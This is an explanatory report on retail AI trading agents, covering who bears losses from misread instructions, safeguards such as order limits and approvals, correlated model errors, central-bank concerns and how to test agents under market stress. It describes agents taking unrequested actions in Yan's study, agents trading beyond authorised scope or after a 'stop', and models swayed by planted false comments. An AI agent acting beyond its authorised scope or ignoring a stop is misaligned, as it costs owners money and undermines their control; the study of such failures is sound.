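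| Public's agents | Judging whether a strategy is suitable, and verifying the instructions before switching the agent on | The customer approves each agent before it goes live, and all its actions stay inside Public's system |
| SoFi's Composer | The final decision on every trade | Composer doesn't monitor individual investments unless it says otherwise in writing |

Robinhood's two statements can both be true if its staff look at an agent's activity only after a complaint. But with an outside agent, Robinhood receives only the tool calls, and its launch announcement doesn't explain how staff would see what the customer typed. Customers who use outside agents should therefore keep their own copies of their conversations.

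Robinhood may have better records for its in-app agent. During employee testing, it logged the prompts and the agent's output, memory and actions. If the company keeps the same records for customers and lets customers see them, those records, together with the time each message arrived, would be enough to investigate most of the failures in this field.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects customers of US brokerages only when a brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing, so it doesn't cover losses from an unwanted trade. When it does apply, it covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. Suppose an agent buys $2,000 of Ford stock when the customer asked for $200, and the shares fall by a tenth. The customer has lost $200 but still has every share the agent bought, so SIPC has nothing to replace. If the brokerage then failed and the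 shares went missing, SIPC would help to recover them but wouldn't refund the $200.

### Is the agent the customer's tool?

On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Paul Atkins, chair of the SEC, about these disclaimers (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They repeated the brokers' warning that agents may "misinterpret instructions" and argued that the disclaimers leave it unclear whether brokers, AI developers or investors are legally responsible. A press release the next day, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), lists eight members, but the letter has seven signatures.

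The lawmakers put 13 questions to the SEC and requested written answers by 31 July. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's usual obligations, such as supervising trading, keeping records and getting customers the best available terms. They also asked whether the SEC requires limits on order size or approval of trades, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. The answer about obligations matters most to a customer with an unwanted trade, because a disclaimer doesn't necessarily release a broker from duties the law imposes.

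Brokers argue that the agent is the customer's tool. Robinhood tells customers that when they place orders through an agent, "all investment decisions are yours." This argument is reasonable for an outside agent, because the customer chose the model and wrote the instruction, while the broker saw neither the instruction nor the model's reasoning. If brokers had to pay for every misreading, they would have to read customers' conversations with other companies' products or refuse to connect to those products.

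The lawmakers object that investors reasonably expect the usual protections when they trade through a registered broker, whatever software places the order. They add that AI developers have so far operated largely outside securities regulation. Customers therefore bear the losses from errors in a model they can't inspect, and the model's developer may owe them little. Robinhood earns money when it sends customers' orders to trading firms, so it can profit from an agent's trade, even one the customer didn't want.

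The tool argument is weaker for an agent inside the broker's own app. Robinhood says in the employee agreement that an outside company supplies the language model but that it provides and operates the tools, skills and interface around the model itself. If such an agent keeps buying because the software around the model lost an instruction or delivered "stop" too late, the fault lies in software the broker runs. Yet Robinhood's public page for the in-app product has the same disclaimer as its page for outside agents, including the statement that Robinhood doesn't control or supervise "these AI agents."

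Dividing losses according to who could have prevented them would be fairer. A customer who wrote "cut my risk" and switched off approvals would bear the loss from a reasonable but unwanted reading. The company running the harness would pay if it lost the customer's spending limit. Applying this rule would require the logs, which the companies usually hold.

In its latest oversight report, FINRA told brokers to look closely at agents that may act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority," according to Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026). A broker can examine its own agent far more easily than one that a customer brings from outside.

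### What each safeguard would stop

Until regulators settle who pays, customers depend on the products' safeguards. These work against different failures:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | No individual trade, but it limits the total loss | Any unwanted trade the account can afford |
| Limit on each order | Orders that are far too large | Wrong orders of a normal size, and a long run of small ones |
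| Approval of each trade | Visible errors, such as the wrong company or amount | Trades the agent should have made but didn't, and errors the approval screen doesn't show |
| Restating the instruction | Misreadings, before the agent trades | Mistakes the agent makes after restating it correctly |

A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped Lobstar Wilde if ordinary code had calculated the value of the tokens. It would not stop an agent following the ROAR rule from buying $100 of shares at each of 72 checks, because each purchase would be within the limit. With a separate account containing $1,250, the agent could make only 12 purchases, but the customer would still have $1,200 in ROAR instead of $100. A daily limit of $100 on purchases of ROAR would prevent this.

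A separate account caps the loss only if the agent can't borrow. Robinhood warned its testers that they could lose more than their initial investment if they opened the account with margin (money borrowed from the broker). A separate account also doesn't limit what the agent can see. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that an outside agent can trade in only one of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can see the balances, holdings and order history of all of them.

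Approval and restating are easy to confuse because one screen can both restate a single order and ask the customer to approve it. Robinhood's *Cortex Agreement*, which covers a separate assistant, describes an order form that the assistant fills in from "its interpretation of your intent" and that the customer must confirm. If a customer asked for $200 of Ford and the form named another company, the customer could see the mistake and cancel.

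A standing instruction needs more than an order form. For the ROAR rule, the agent should say that it will measure the fall from the previous day's close and buy at most once a day. The customer could then correct any misreading once, before any trade. But MintEval showed that a correct description doesn't guarantee correct code, so the customer also needs to see what the program would have done on past prices, including during a crash.

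An approval screen can't help if the agent places no order. If faulty code misses a sale during a crash, the customer sees nothing to approve and may assume that the agent is still watching the price. Approvals help more when the model is slow to read a "stop" message, because the customer can reject the next order in the meantime.

### People approve things they didn't ask for

All of this assumes that customers reject trades they don't want. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar assumption in August. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading bank transactions.

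Participants used one of three designs. Some had to approve every action. Others had a model review the actions and refer doubtful ones to them, including all seven unrequested actions. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Average number of approval requests | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
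|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model reviews first | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Participants who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

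The approval rates aren't fully comparable, because participants who had chosen "never" didn't receive those requests. That can't explain the whole gap, because the approval rate would still be 58% if every unrequested action stopped by a "never" rule were counted as a refusal. The statistical evidence for a difference in blocking is stronger in the comparison with the approve-everything design than in the comparison with the model's review.

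In 56 cases, participants received a request to approve an action they had earlier said the agent should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Even so, participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

People with real money at stake might take more care than Yan's participants, who had nothing to lose. The four categories were also so broad that "never" could block useful actions. The "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions but also 11 necessary ones. More specific rules might have worked better.

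A customer who tells a trading agent to "check with me before any big sale" has written an "ask" rule. This lets them refuse, but in a falling market they might approve a sale they had earlier wanted to rule out. A "never" rule, such as "Never sell the Ford shares my father left me," prohibits the sale in advance if the broker's software enforces it. The software should identify the shares by their ticker instead of using a model to interpret the rule. When Yan used a model to sort tools into categories, simulated "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

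### Paying for the mistakes that remain

Safeguards will miss some errors, so another approach is to arrange compensation in advance. In April 2026, researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs, proposed the Agentic Risk Standard. Lichtenberg describes it as a set of rules for holding money, filing claims and triggering repayment when an agent fails.

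The standard has three parts. An escrow account holds the agent provider's fee until someone verifies that the agent has done the job. The provider also puts up collateral before the agent can use the customer's money. An underwriter can charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer if the agent fails. Escrow may be enough for a written report, where the customer risks little more than the fee, but a trade can lose the customer's money before anyone checks the result. The proposal therefore relies on underwriting for financial tasks.

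Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance each month of making a mistake that costs its owner $400. The expected cost is $2 a month, and an underwriter would charge somewhat more to cover its expenses. If a crash raised the chance to 2% and the cost to $2,000, the expected cost would be $40 a month. An underwriter that had set its premium using data from calm months would be charging far too little.

The researchers acknowledge that accurate pricing will be the main obstacle. The underwriter would need to know how often trading agents misread instructions in a crash, which none of the existing studies measured. It would also have to distinguish a misreading from a bad investment. If an owner asked an agent to "put $200 into something safe" and it bought Ford shares that then fell, the owner and the underwriter could easily disagree about which it was.

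## Could many agents misread the same event at once?

An underwriter who insures many trading agents needs their mistakes to happen at different times, but they may happen together. In a demonstration of Robinhood's in-app agents, the customer chose from three models made by two companies, and many customers will type similar instructions. If the models misread a piece of news in the same way, the agents will send similar orders at the same time. Those orders will move the price, and the new price may trigger orders from agents that read the news correctly.

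### One thousand agents and one mistake

Suppose 1,000 customers each own $1,000 of shares in the same company and have told their agents, "Sell if there's a serious accounting problem." The company then reorganises its divisions and, as is routine, restates last year's results to match. Each agent has a 10% chance of mistaking this for a serious accounting problem and selling.

| | Agents err independently | Agents share one error |
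|---|---|---|
| Average number that sell | 100 | 100 |
| What usually happens | Between about 80 and 120 sell | Nobody sells nine times in ten, and all 1,000 sell the tenth time |
| Sales in a bad case | About $130,000 | $1 million |

Each customer faces the same 10% risk in both columns, so tests of a single agent can't show which column applies.

Suppose also that every $100,000 of sales lowers the price by 0.5%. Independent mistakes would lower it by about 0.5%, which few people would notice. If all 1,000 agents sold, the price would fall 5%. Agents told to sell after a 5% fall would then sell too, and if they held $400,000 of shares, the price would drop another 2%. These later sales would follow the owners' instructions exactly, so an investigator who looked only at them would find no misreading.

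Real agents probably fall between the two columns. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula that shows how much of the agents' individual errors remains after averaging:

variance of the average error = (1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² / *N* + *ρ* × *σ*²

Here *N* is the number of agents, *σ*² is the variance of one agent's error, and *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents' errors. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second doesn't. In the example, *σ*² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If errors are uncorrelated, the share of agents selling by mistake typically differs from 10% by about 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 agents and 0.03 points with a million. If the correlation is 0.1, it differs by about 9.5 points in both cases.

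### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in two large collections of test results. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about double the baseline rate. The more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

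Asking several models and taking the majority answer is a weak safeguard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

None of those tests involved trading. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the share's true value, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how similar the rest was across models. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. But seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears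 in six of them, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. Two models may also respond alike for good reasons.

Agents that act alike can even make prices more accurate. In a simulated market for one asset, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models, and the price stayed closer to its true value. Then they showed every agent, in every round, eight false comments saying that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did when all the traders were random. The models had always traded in the right direction when given ordinary mixed commentary, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 42% of the time when given the false comments.

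The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so this was closer to manipulation than to misreading. The result is good evidence of how far a shared error can push a price, but not of how often agents would make one without being told to.

### Thirty copies of one model

Agents that share a model don't always act alike. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a run on an investment fund with 50 investors. Twenty always stayed, and the other 30 chose between staying and withdrawing a guaranteed $1. The fund had to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out each dollar, which left less for those who stayed.

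Suppose an investor who stays in the fund gets $1.20 if nobody withdraws, but only about $0.79 if the other 29 active investors all do. Staying and withdrawing pay the same if exactly 20 others withdraw, so the best decision depends on what the investor expects the others to do. The exceptions are when the fund's prospects are so poor that it's best to withdraw whatever the others do, or so good that it's best to stay.

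The researchers first used Q-learning algorithms, simple programs that learn the value of each action by trial and error. When the fund could fail and pay nothing, the algorithms withdrew far too readily. They withdrew whenever the fund's chance of paying out was below about 85%, although staying was the better choice above about 77%, whatever the others did. Each failure lowered the value an algorithm assigned to staying, and once it began withdrawing, it had little chance to learn that staying usually paid.

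Next, the researchers ran 30 copies of DeepSeek R1, a language model from 2025, with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero. The copies barely reacted to the risk of failure. They all made the same choice when the fund's prospects were clearly good or bad, but split when the prospects were less clear. In their written reasoning, some predicted that the other investors would stay, some predicted that they would withdraw, and some rated both equally likely. They calculated the break-even number of withdrawals almost perfectly, so they had the rules right and differed only in their predictions about the other investors.

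The split weakens the assumption that agents running the same model will behave the same way. The prompt gave no basis for predicting what the other investors would do, and tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make identical copies choose differently. An underspecified trading instruction might have the same effect, with some agents taking "cut my risk" to mean selling shares and others taking it to mean diversifying. Agents are probably more likely to share a misreading when the news seems to point clearly to one action, because the copies moved together in that situation.

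Varied behaviour isn't necessarily safer, because a fund manager can't easily plan for withdrawals when any share of investors may withdraw. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the ECB, describes a partial remedy. When each copy of the model received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's prospects, the copies' expectations of one another converged and their behaviour became easier to predict. They could still all withdraw if every estimate was low enough.

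Fewer copies withdrew when the researchers removed every mention of funds and money from the prompt but kept the payoffs. The experiment tested only one language model, on one-off decisions, and had no market price that withdrawals could push down.

### Correct orders can deepen the fall

Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, simulated that missing step in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, using a market in which agents usually managed 5% of all shares. The simulated agents followed formulas, so they could share a mistaken view but couldn't misread a sentence. Kohli set the largest provider's share of clients at 80.5%, its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

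With these settings, the agents' views were only as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients they served. The figure depends partly on Kohli's assumption that 40% of the variation in views comes from clients' own circumstances. If that share were 80%, the same formula would give about six independent investors.

Kohli then gave one provider's agents a false, pessimistic view of the market for five days:

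| Share of agents using that provider | Largest resulting fall in the market |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.05% |
| 40% | 0.67% |
| 10% | 0.19% |

Using more providers limits the damage from one provider's error. But it barely changed the worst market-wide falls in the simulation, because agents with different views mostly moved money from one share to another. Those falls came from selling rules that took effect at the same time, such as one that halved a client's holdings after a 15% loss. If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 2% becomes 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4%. Kohli reduced the worst falls by 63% by varying the rules between clients, spreading sales over several days and adding a circuit breaker on the agents' own trading.

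The agents' effect also depended on how fast the market fell. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, when they sold early and began buying again before prices reached their lowest point.

Robinhood's agent accounts held $250 million in October, and even 5% of the US stock market would be thousands of times that. If those accounts all misread the same event, they could plausibly move a small company's shares or a thinly traded crypto token, but not the whole market.

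### The Bank of England's concerns

In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility under stress, especially if their objectives drifted from the original goals or from those of public policy (Breeden, 2026). Similar responses and drifting objectives need different remedies, because agents can respond alike while doing what their owners asked, and an agent whose objective has drifted may pursue something else even if it understands its instructions perfectly.

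Breeden also said that trading firms were, for now, mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Their use of it may not have changed much by 20 November. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported that human traders expected to keep their work for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. The traders have an obvious interest in predicting this. Retail customers have already let agents place orders, so the first misreading shared by many agents may well happen in small retail accounts.

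The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system, discussed agents again in November. It said in its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and the risk that agents act against the objectives their developers and users intended. The committee didn't name the incidents in its headline judgements. It also warned there that firms increasingly rely on the same technology providers, so trouble at one can affect many firms at once.

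The committee saw recent evidence that simple rules can amplify a fall in prices without any misreading. One example in the record is trading by South Korean exchange-traded funds that use borrowed money and have to sell as prices drop.

A shared misreading could also spread unnoticed. At a June meeting recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry and academic experts observed that correlated errors may spread slowly across firms and become apparent only when someone compares the firms. The experts were giving their own views, not the Bank's. A broker that sees a few hundred odd sales might attribute them to its own customers, while three other brokers do the same.

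### Project Logos

A UK parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. In a letter published in April, the Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations that focused in part on herding by agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

One such effort is Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The researchers will compare the agents' decisions with those of rule-based managers under controlled conditions, looking at how the agents interpret information, divide up money and respond to constraints over time. A BIS poster,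 also titled *Project Logos*, adds that the researchers want to find what drives correlated behaviour, whether stress amplifies it, and which interventions change it.

The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. The project page, last updated on 4 June, lists Logos as ongoing and gives no results.

The design is better suited to studying herding than misreading. If the language models sell together and the rule-based managers don't, the models may have misread their constraints, or they may have understood them and made the same forecast. To tell which happened, the researchers would need to record what each constraint was meant to require and check every order against it. The simulated managers also run portfolios for institutions, so the results may not apply to customers who type a one-sentence instruction into a phone.

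Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering AI-related turmoil as one option for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided.

### Should regulators be able to halt the market?

Breeden asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty models caused a meltdown. Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers because they work whatever kind of AI is trading.

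The case for a trading halt is that it stops every agent at once, whereas each owner can stop only one of the thousands that share an error. A halt also gives people time to check the news and buyers time to return. A five-second pause in futures trading appears to have given buyers that time in the 2010 flash crash.

But a halt has to start at the right moment. The existing US rule pauses the whole market after a 7% fall and could easily miss a shared misreading, since the worst single-provider error in Kohli's simulation lowered the market by about 1%. A halt also doesn't correct the misreading. In the accounting example, the agents would have the same instruction and the same news when trading resumed, and might send the same orders again.

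Halts also hurt people who had nothing to do with the error. A family selling shares to complete a house purchase would have to wait, and a pension fund couldn't hedge against a further fall. According to the Bank of England record, the financial system must keep delivering vital services through cyberattacks and outages. A market-wide halt would deliberately interrupt one of those services.

Regulators could instead stop only the agents. A member of the Bank of England consortium suggested kill switches for when consumers' agents drive behaviour on a large scale. That would keep the market open to everyone else, but it would remove agents that were buying. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, well-informed agents kept the price closer to its true value, so switching them off could make a fall worse. An owner who relied on an agent to sell at a certain price would also have nothing monitoring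 the market.

A pause on new orders from agents is still the better first step, with a halt for everyone as a last resort. The pause would do the least harm if brokers kept existing stop orders active and let customers trade by hand. Brokers would also have to know which orders came from agents. Robinhood can tell because it gives agents separate accounts, but a customer at another broker could connect a model to an ordinary trading program without the broker knowing.

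## What would a test have to show before calm-market results could be trusted?

An owner who has run an agent through six quiet months knows how it interpreted its instructions while prices barely moved. To rely on that record in a crash, the owner would need evidence that market stress doesn't change how the agent interprets an instruction, or changes it by a predictable amount. Nobody has yet published such evidence. A suitable test would give agents the same instructions in calm and stressed markets and compare the orders they place with what the owner meant.

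### Fix the meaning first

Suppose an owner of 100 shares in a chipmaker writes two versions of one instruction. The clear version is "If the chipmaker falls 5% or more from the previous close, sell 50 shares at the market price." The vague version is "Trim the chipmaker if things look bad."

Before any agent sees the instructions, several qualified people, perhaps five licensed brokers, read each version alongside the state of the account and the market at a particular moment. Working separately, they write down every order the owner would have accepted. They don't see later prices or an agent's answer, because someone who knows that the price recovered will be tempted to call a sale a mistake.

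The brokers won't always agree. If the price has just fallen 6%, four of them might read the vague version as allowing a sale of 25 to 50 shares, while the fifth would phone the owner first. The designers should record that split instead of settling it by a vote. In this case, they could accept either a sale in that range or a question to the owner, and count a sale of all 100 shares as an error. If the brokers split evenly on whether to sell at all, asking the owner is the only safe response.

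The designers can also use the record to compare the agents with people. They can set aside each reader in turn and check how often that person's order falls outside what the other four accepted. If this happens 10% of the time in calm moments and 20% in stressed ones, the instructions have become harder to interpret. An agent whose error rate rises by the same amount has done no worse than a broker would.

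### Put the same decision in two markets

The right answers in an ordinary month and in a crash would differ too much for a useful comparison. The 5% rule might never apply in the ordinary month but apply six times in the crash. An agent that ignored the rule completely would then have a perfect record in the calm market.

A better design uses matched price paths, where a price path is the series of prices the agent sees during a run. Both paths lead to the same decision through different conditions:

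| | Calm path | Stressed path |
|---|---|---|
| Typical daily move in the past month | 1% | 4% |
| Previous close | $100 | $100 |
| Price now | $94 | $94 |
| Account | 100 shares and $2,000 in cash | 100 shares and $2,000 in cash |
| Correct order under the clear version | Sell 50 shares | Sell 50 shares |

The test should also include cases where the agent should not trade, such as a 1% fall on both paths, to catch agents that sell too readily.

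The vague version needs more care because a 6% fall may be alarming after a quiet month but unremarkable after a volatile one, so the readers may accept different orders on the two paths. The main comparison should use only the moments when they accepted the same orders on both paths. The other moments can separately test whether an agent notices when the market has changed what an instruction means.

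The account balance has to be the same in the calm and volatile tests so that pressure to win back losses doesn't distort the comparison. The news should be the same length in both, since a difference in length could also distort it. Time pressure needs a separate comparison, in which the price keeps moving while the model reasons.

### Change one thing at a time

Besides the market, the designers should vary how clear the wording is, how long the session lasts, and whether and when a stop message arrives. The session can be either short, or long enough to trigger compaction. The stop message can be absent, arrive while the agent is idle, or arrive while the harness is running a tool call. With two markets and two wordings, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. Comparing two combinations that differ in only one feature shows the effect of that feature.

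Long sessions must contain the same amount of text in the calm and stressed markets. Otherwise, compaction could come sooner in the stressed market, and an instruction lost that way could be mistaken for one misread because of market stress. The stop message must also arrive at the same step of the same order each time, since a few seconds can determine whether the model reads it before or after the order goes out.

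To tell misreadings from other failures, the designers also need complete logs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, surveyed work on trading agents and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. They also report that agents given identical inputs don't reliably make the same decision, so one run of each combination would show very little.

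### Score interpretation apart from profit

Five measures would cover most of what an owner needs to know:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Match with intended action | The share of decisions at which the agent did something the readers accepted |
| Rate of useful questions | The share of the agent's questions that would settle a point on which the readers disagreed |
| Orders sent after a stop | The number of orders that went out after the owner sent the message, with a separate count for those the model wrote after reading it |
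| Actions beyond scope | The share of runs with at least one action that no reader thought the owner had authorised |
| Loss from misreading alone | What the account would have been worth after the intended order, minus what it was worth after the misread one, at the same market prices |

An agent that asked only one question in 100 runs would score 100% for useful questions if that question was good. The results should therefore also include the share of unclear moments at which the agent asked anything.

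The loss figure applies only to runs in which the logs suggest a misreading, and even then it can mislead. Suppose an agent sells all 100 shares at $94 when the owner wanted to sell 50. If the price later drops to $80, the account holds $9,400 instead of $8,700, so the owner is $700 better off. If the price rises to $104, the account holds $9,400 instead of $9,900, so the owner is $500 worse off. If a test ranked agents by profit, the same error would raise or lower an agent's rank depending on whether the price later fell or rose. The test should also report gains and losses from misreadings separately, because they could cancel out in an average.

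Ranking agents by profit can put an unreliable one first. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), a benchmark for portfolio-managing agents, scored their decision process separately from their returns. The highest Sharpe ratio, 9.82, came from a version of Qwen3 that completed only five of 26 decision rounds. The best ratio from an agent that reliably finished was 3.21.

The agents' explanations could not replace a list of intended orders. A separate model rated how well each portfolio followed from the agent's stated analysis, and the average score was 2.12 out of 5. Some of the mismatch came from ordinary code that adjusted the agents' choices afterwards, rather than from the models.

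### Isolate the effect of stress on interpretation

Suppose the test produces these error rates:

| Wording | Calm market | Stressed market | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| Vague | 12% | 30% | 18 points |

It would be wrong to blame misreading for all 18 points. Errors also rose on the clear instruction, which leaves little to interpret, perhaps because the agent made more arithmetic slips when prices moved quickly. Those slips would affect the vague instruction too. Subtracting them gives the extra effect of stress on vague wording:

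(30 − 12) − (6 − 3) = 15 percentage points

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It assumes that stress adds the same number of execution slips under both wordings, but stress might multiply errors instead. Errors on the clear instruction doubled, and doubling the 12% on the vague one gives 24%, which would leave only 6 percentage points to attribute to misreading. The designers should choose between these assumptions before they see the results. They can then check their choice by having reviewers sort a sample of the logged errors into misreadings and execution slips.

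The 15 points also have a margin of error. If each of the four error rates *p* comes from *n* independent runs, the standard error is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four rates. With 300 runs per rate, it is 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 15, from roughly 8 to 22 points.

Before an owner can trust calm-market results, a test has to show that the extra effect is close to zero. Its designers should name the largest extra effect they could tolerate, such as 5 points, and show with 95% confidence that the true effect is smaller. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small test would rarely find one even if it existed. If the error rates were 12% and 3% in both markets, 300 independent runs for each rate in each market would be just enough to rule out an effect of 5 points.

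Calm-market results could still be useful even if stress caused many more errors, as long as the increase was consistent across models. If many different models all made about two and a half times as many errors on vague instructions under stress, an owner whose agent erred 4% of the time in a calm market could plan for 10% in a crash. Showing that the increase is consistent would require testing many models.

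### How much does a clean record prove?

Some failures, such as selling the whole account or continuing to buy after reading "stop", are too serious to tolerate even at a rate of 3%. They may never appear in a test, but we would still need to know how common they could be.

If an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

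(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

A clean record of 300 runs puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, because at any higher rate such a record would occur less than one time in 20. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Even a 1% failure rate would mean about 2,000 wrong decisions if each of Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agent accounts faced the decision once.

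Runs on the same price path aren't independent, though. If a certain sequence of prices confuses an agent once, it will probably do so again. Suppose the 300 runs use ten paths, with 30 runs on each, and the correlation between any two runs on the same path is 0.2. Score each run 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and call the variance of that score *σ*². The total for *m* runs on one path contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to *ρσ*², where *ρ* is the correlation. The variance of the total is therefore

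*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² = *mσ*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

If the runs were independent, the variance of their sum would be only *mσ*². The correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 300 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 44 independent ones. With 44 runs, the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/44) ≈ 6.6%.

This is an approximation, because the correction comes from the variance of an average. A clean record also gives no way to estimate the correlation, so the designers would have to take it from more common errors. But the pattern is clear when the number of paths changes:

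| Paths × runs on each | Total runs | Worth in independent runs | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 × 10 | 300 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 10 × 30 | 300 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 10 × 300 | 3,000 | 49 | 5.9% |
| 1 × 300 | 300 | 5 | 46% |

The bound improves a great deal with new paths but hardly at all with ten times as many runs on the same ten, so replaying a single famous crash 300 times provides almost no evidence about the next one.

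The same correction applies to the 15-point estimate. With ten paths and a correlation of 0.2 for each error rate, its margin of error grows from about 7 points to about 19, so the result would be compatible with no extra effect. Testing the clear and vague wordings on the same paths would recover some of the lost precision, because a difficult path would tend to raise both error rates.

### What a rising year leaves untested

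Qu and Chen's benchmark prevents agents from looking up later data, charges them realistic trading costs and repeats most runs five times. But its main test covered only one, mostly calm year. From June 2025 to June 2026, a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 27% and never fell more than 8.9% from its high. The VIX, which measures the volatility traders expect, had a median of 17 and exceeded 25 on only 7% of days. By Qu and Chen's count, about four or five of the 26 rounds took place under stress.

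Even if those were five independent rounds and an agent made no errors in any of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%. Rounds from the same volatile fortnight would provide even less evidence.

The rising market also hid differences between agents. Qu and Chen removed parts of one agent, including its news, memory and quantitative analysis tools. The most stripped-down version did about half as much analysis, considered no new shares and proposed the largest trades. Any drop in its Sharpe ratio was too small to distinguish from the variation between repeated runs. Qu and Chen attribute this partly to the market, in which almost any sensible portfolio did well, and partly to position limits in the code, which reduced the oversized trades.

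Qu and Chen conclude that a calm year can't test features whose value lies in handling turning points, though an owner who saw only the returns would think the missing features were unnecessary. They also suggest that the agents' cautious portfolios would do well in a downturn. That is plausible, since the full version's worst fall was 4.1%, but the test period included no downturn to check it.

### Crashes the model has already read about

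Replaying past crises, as PortBench did with three of them, is prone to data leakage, which means that information about the answers has got into the model's training data. That data usually includes accounts of those crises.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much leakage inflates trading agents' results. They ran five published designs on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They tested the agents in one period in 2021 and another in late 2024, and the market rose 13% to 14% in each. In the later period, which the model couldn't have read about, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. Because they tested only one period on each side of the cutoff, some of that drop may have had other causes.

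Two further experiments make leakage a more convincing explanation. When Li and colleagues removed major events from the agents' information or replaced real prices with random ones, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. They also asked three models about market history from 2022 and early 2023. The models averaged 85% on prices, where only answers within 1% earned full marks, and 90% on trends.

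In a test of interpretation, a model's memory of past markets could hide a misreading or cause one. A model told to raise cash only in a "systemic downturn" can recognise March 2020 and give the right answer without working out what the owner meant by the phrase. If it also remembers the rebound, it may refuse a sale that the owner's rule required.

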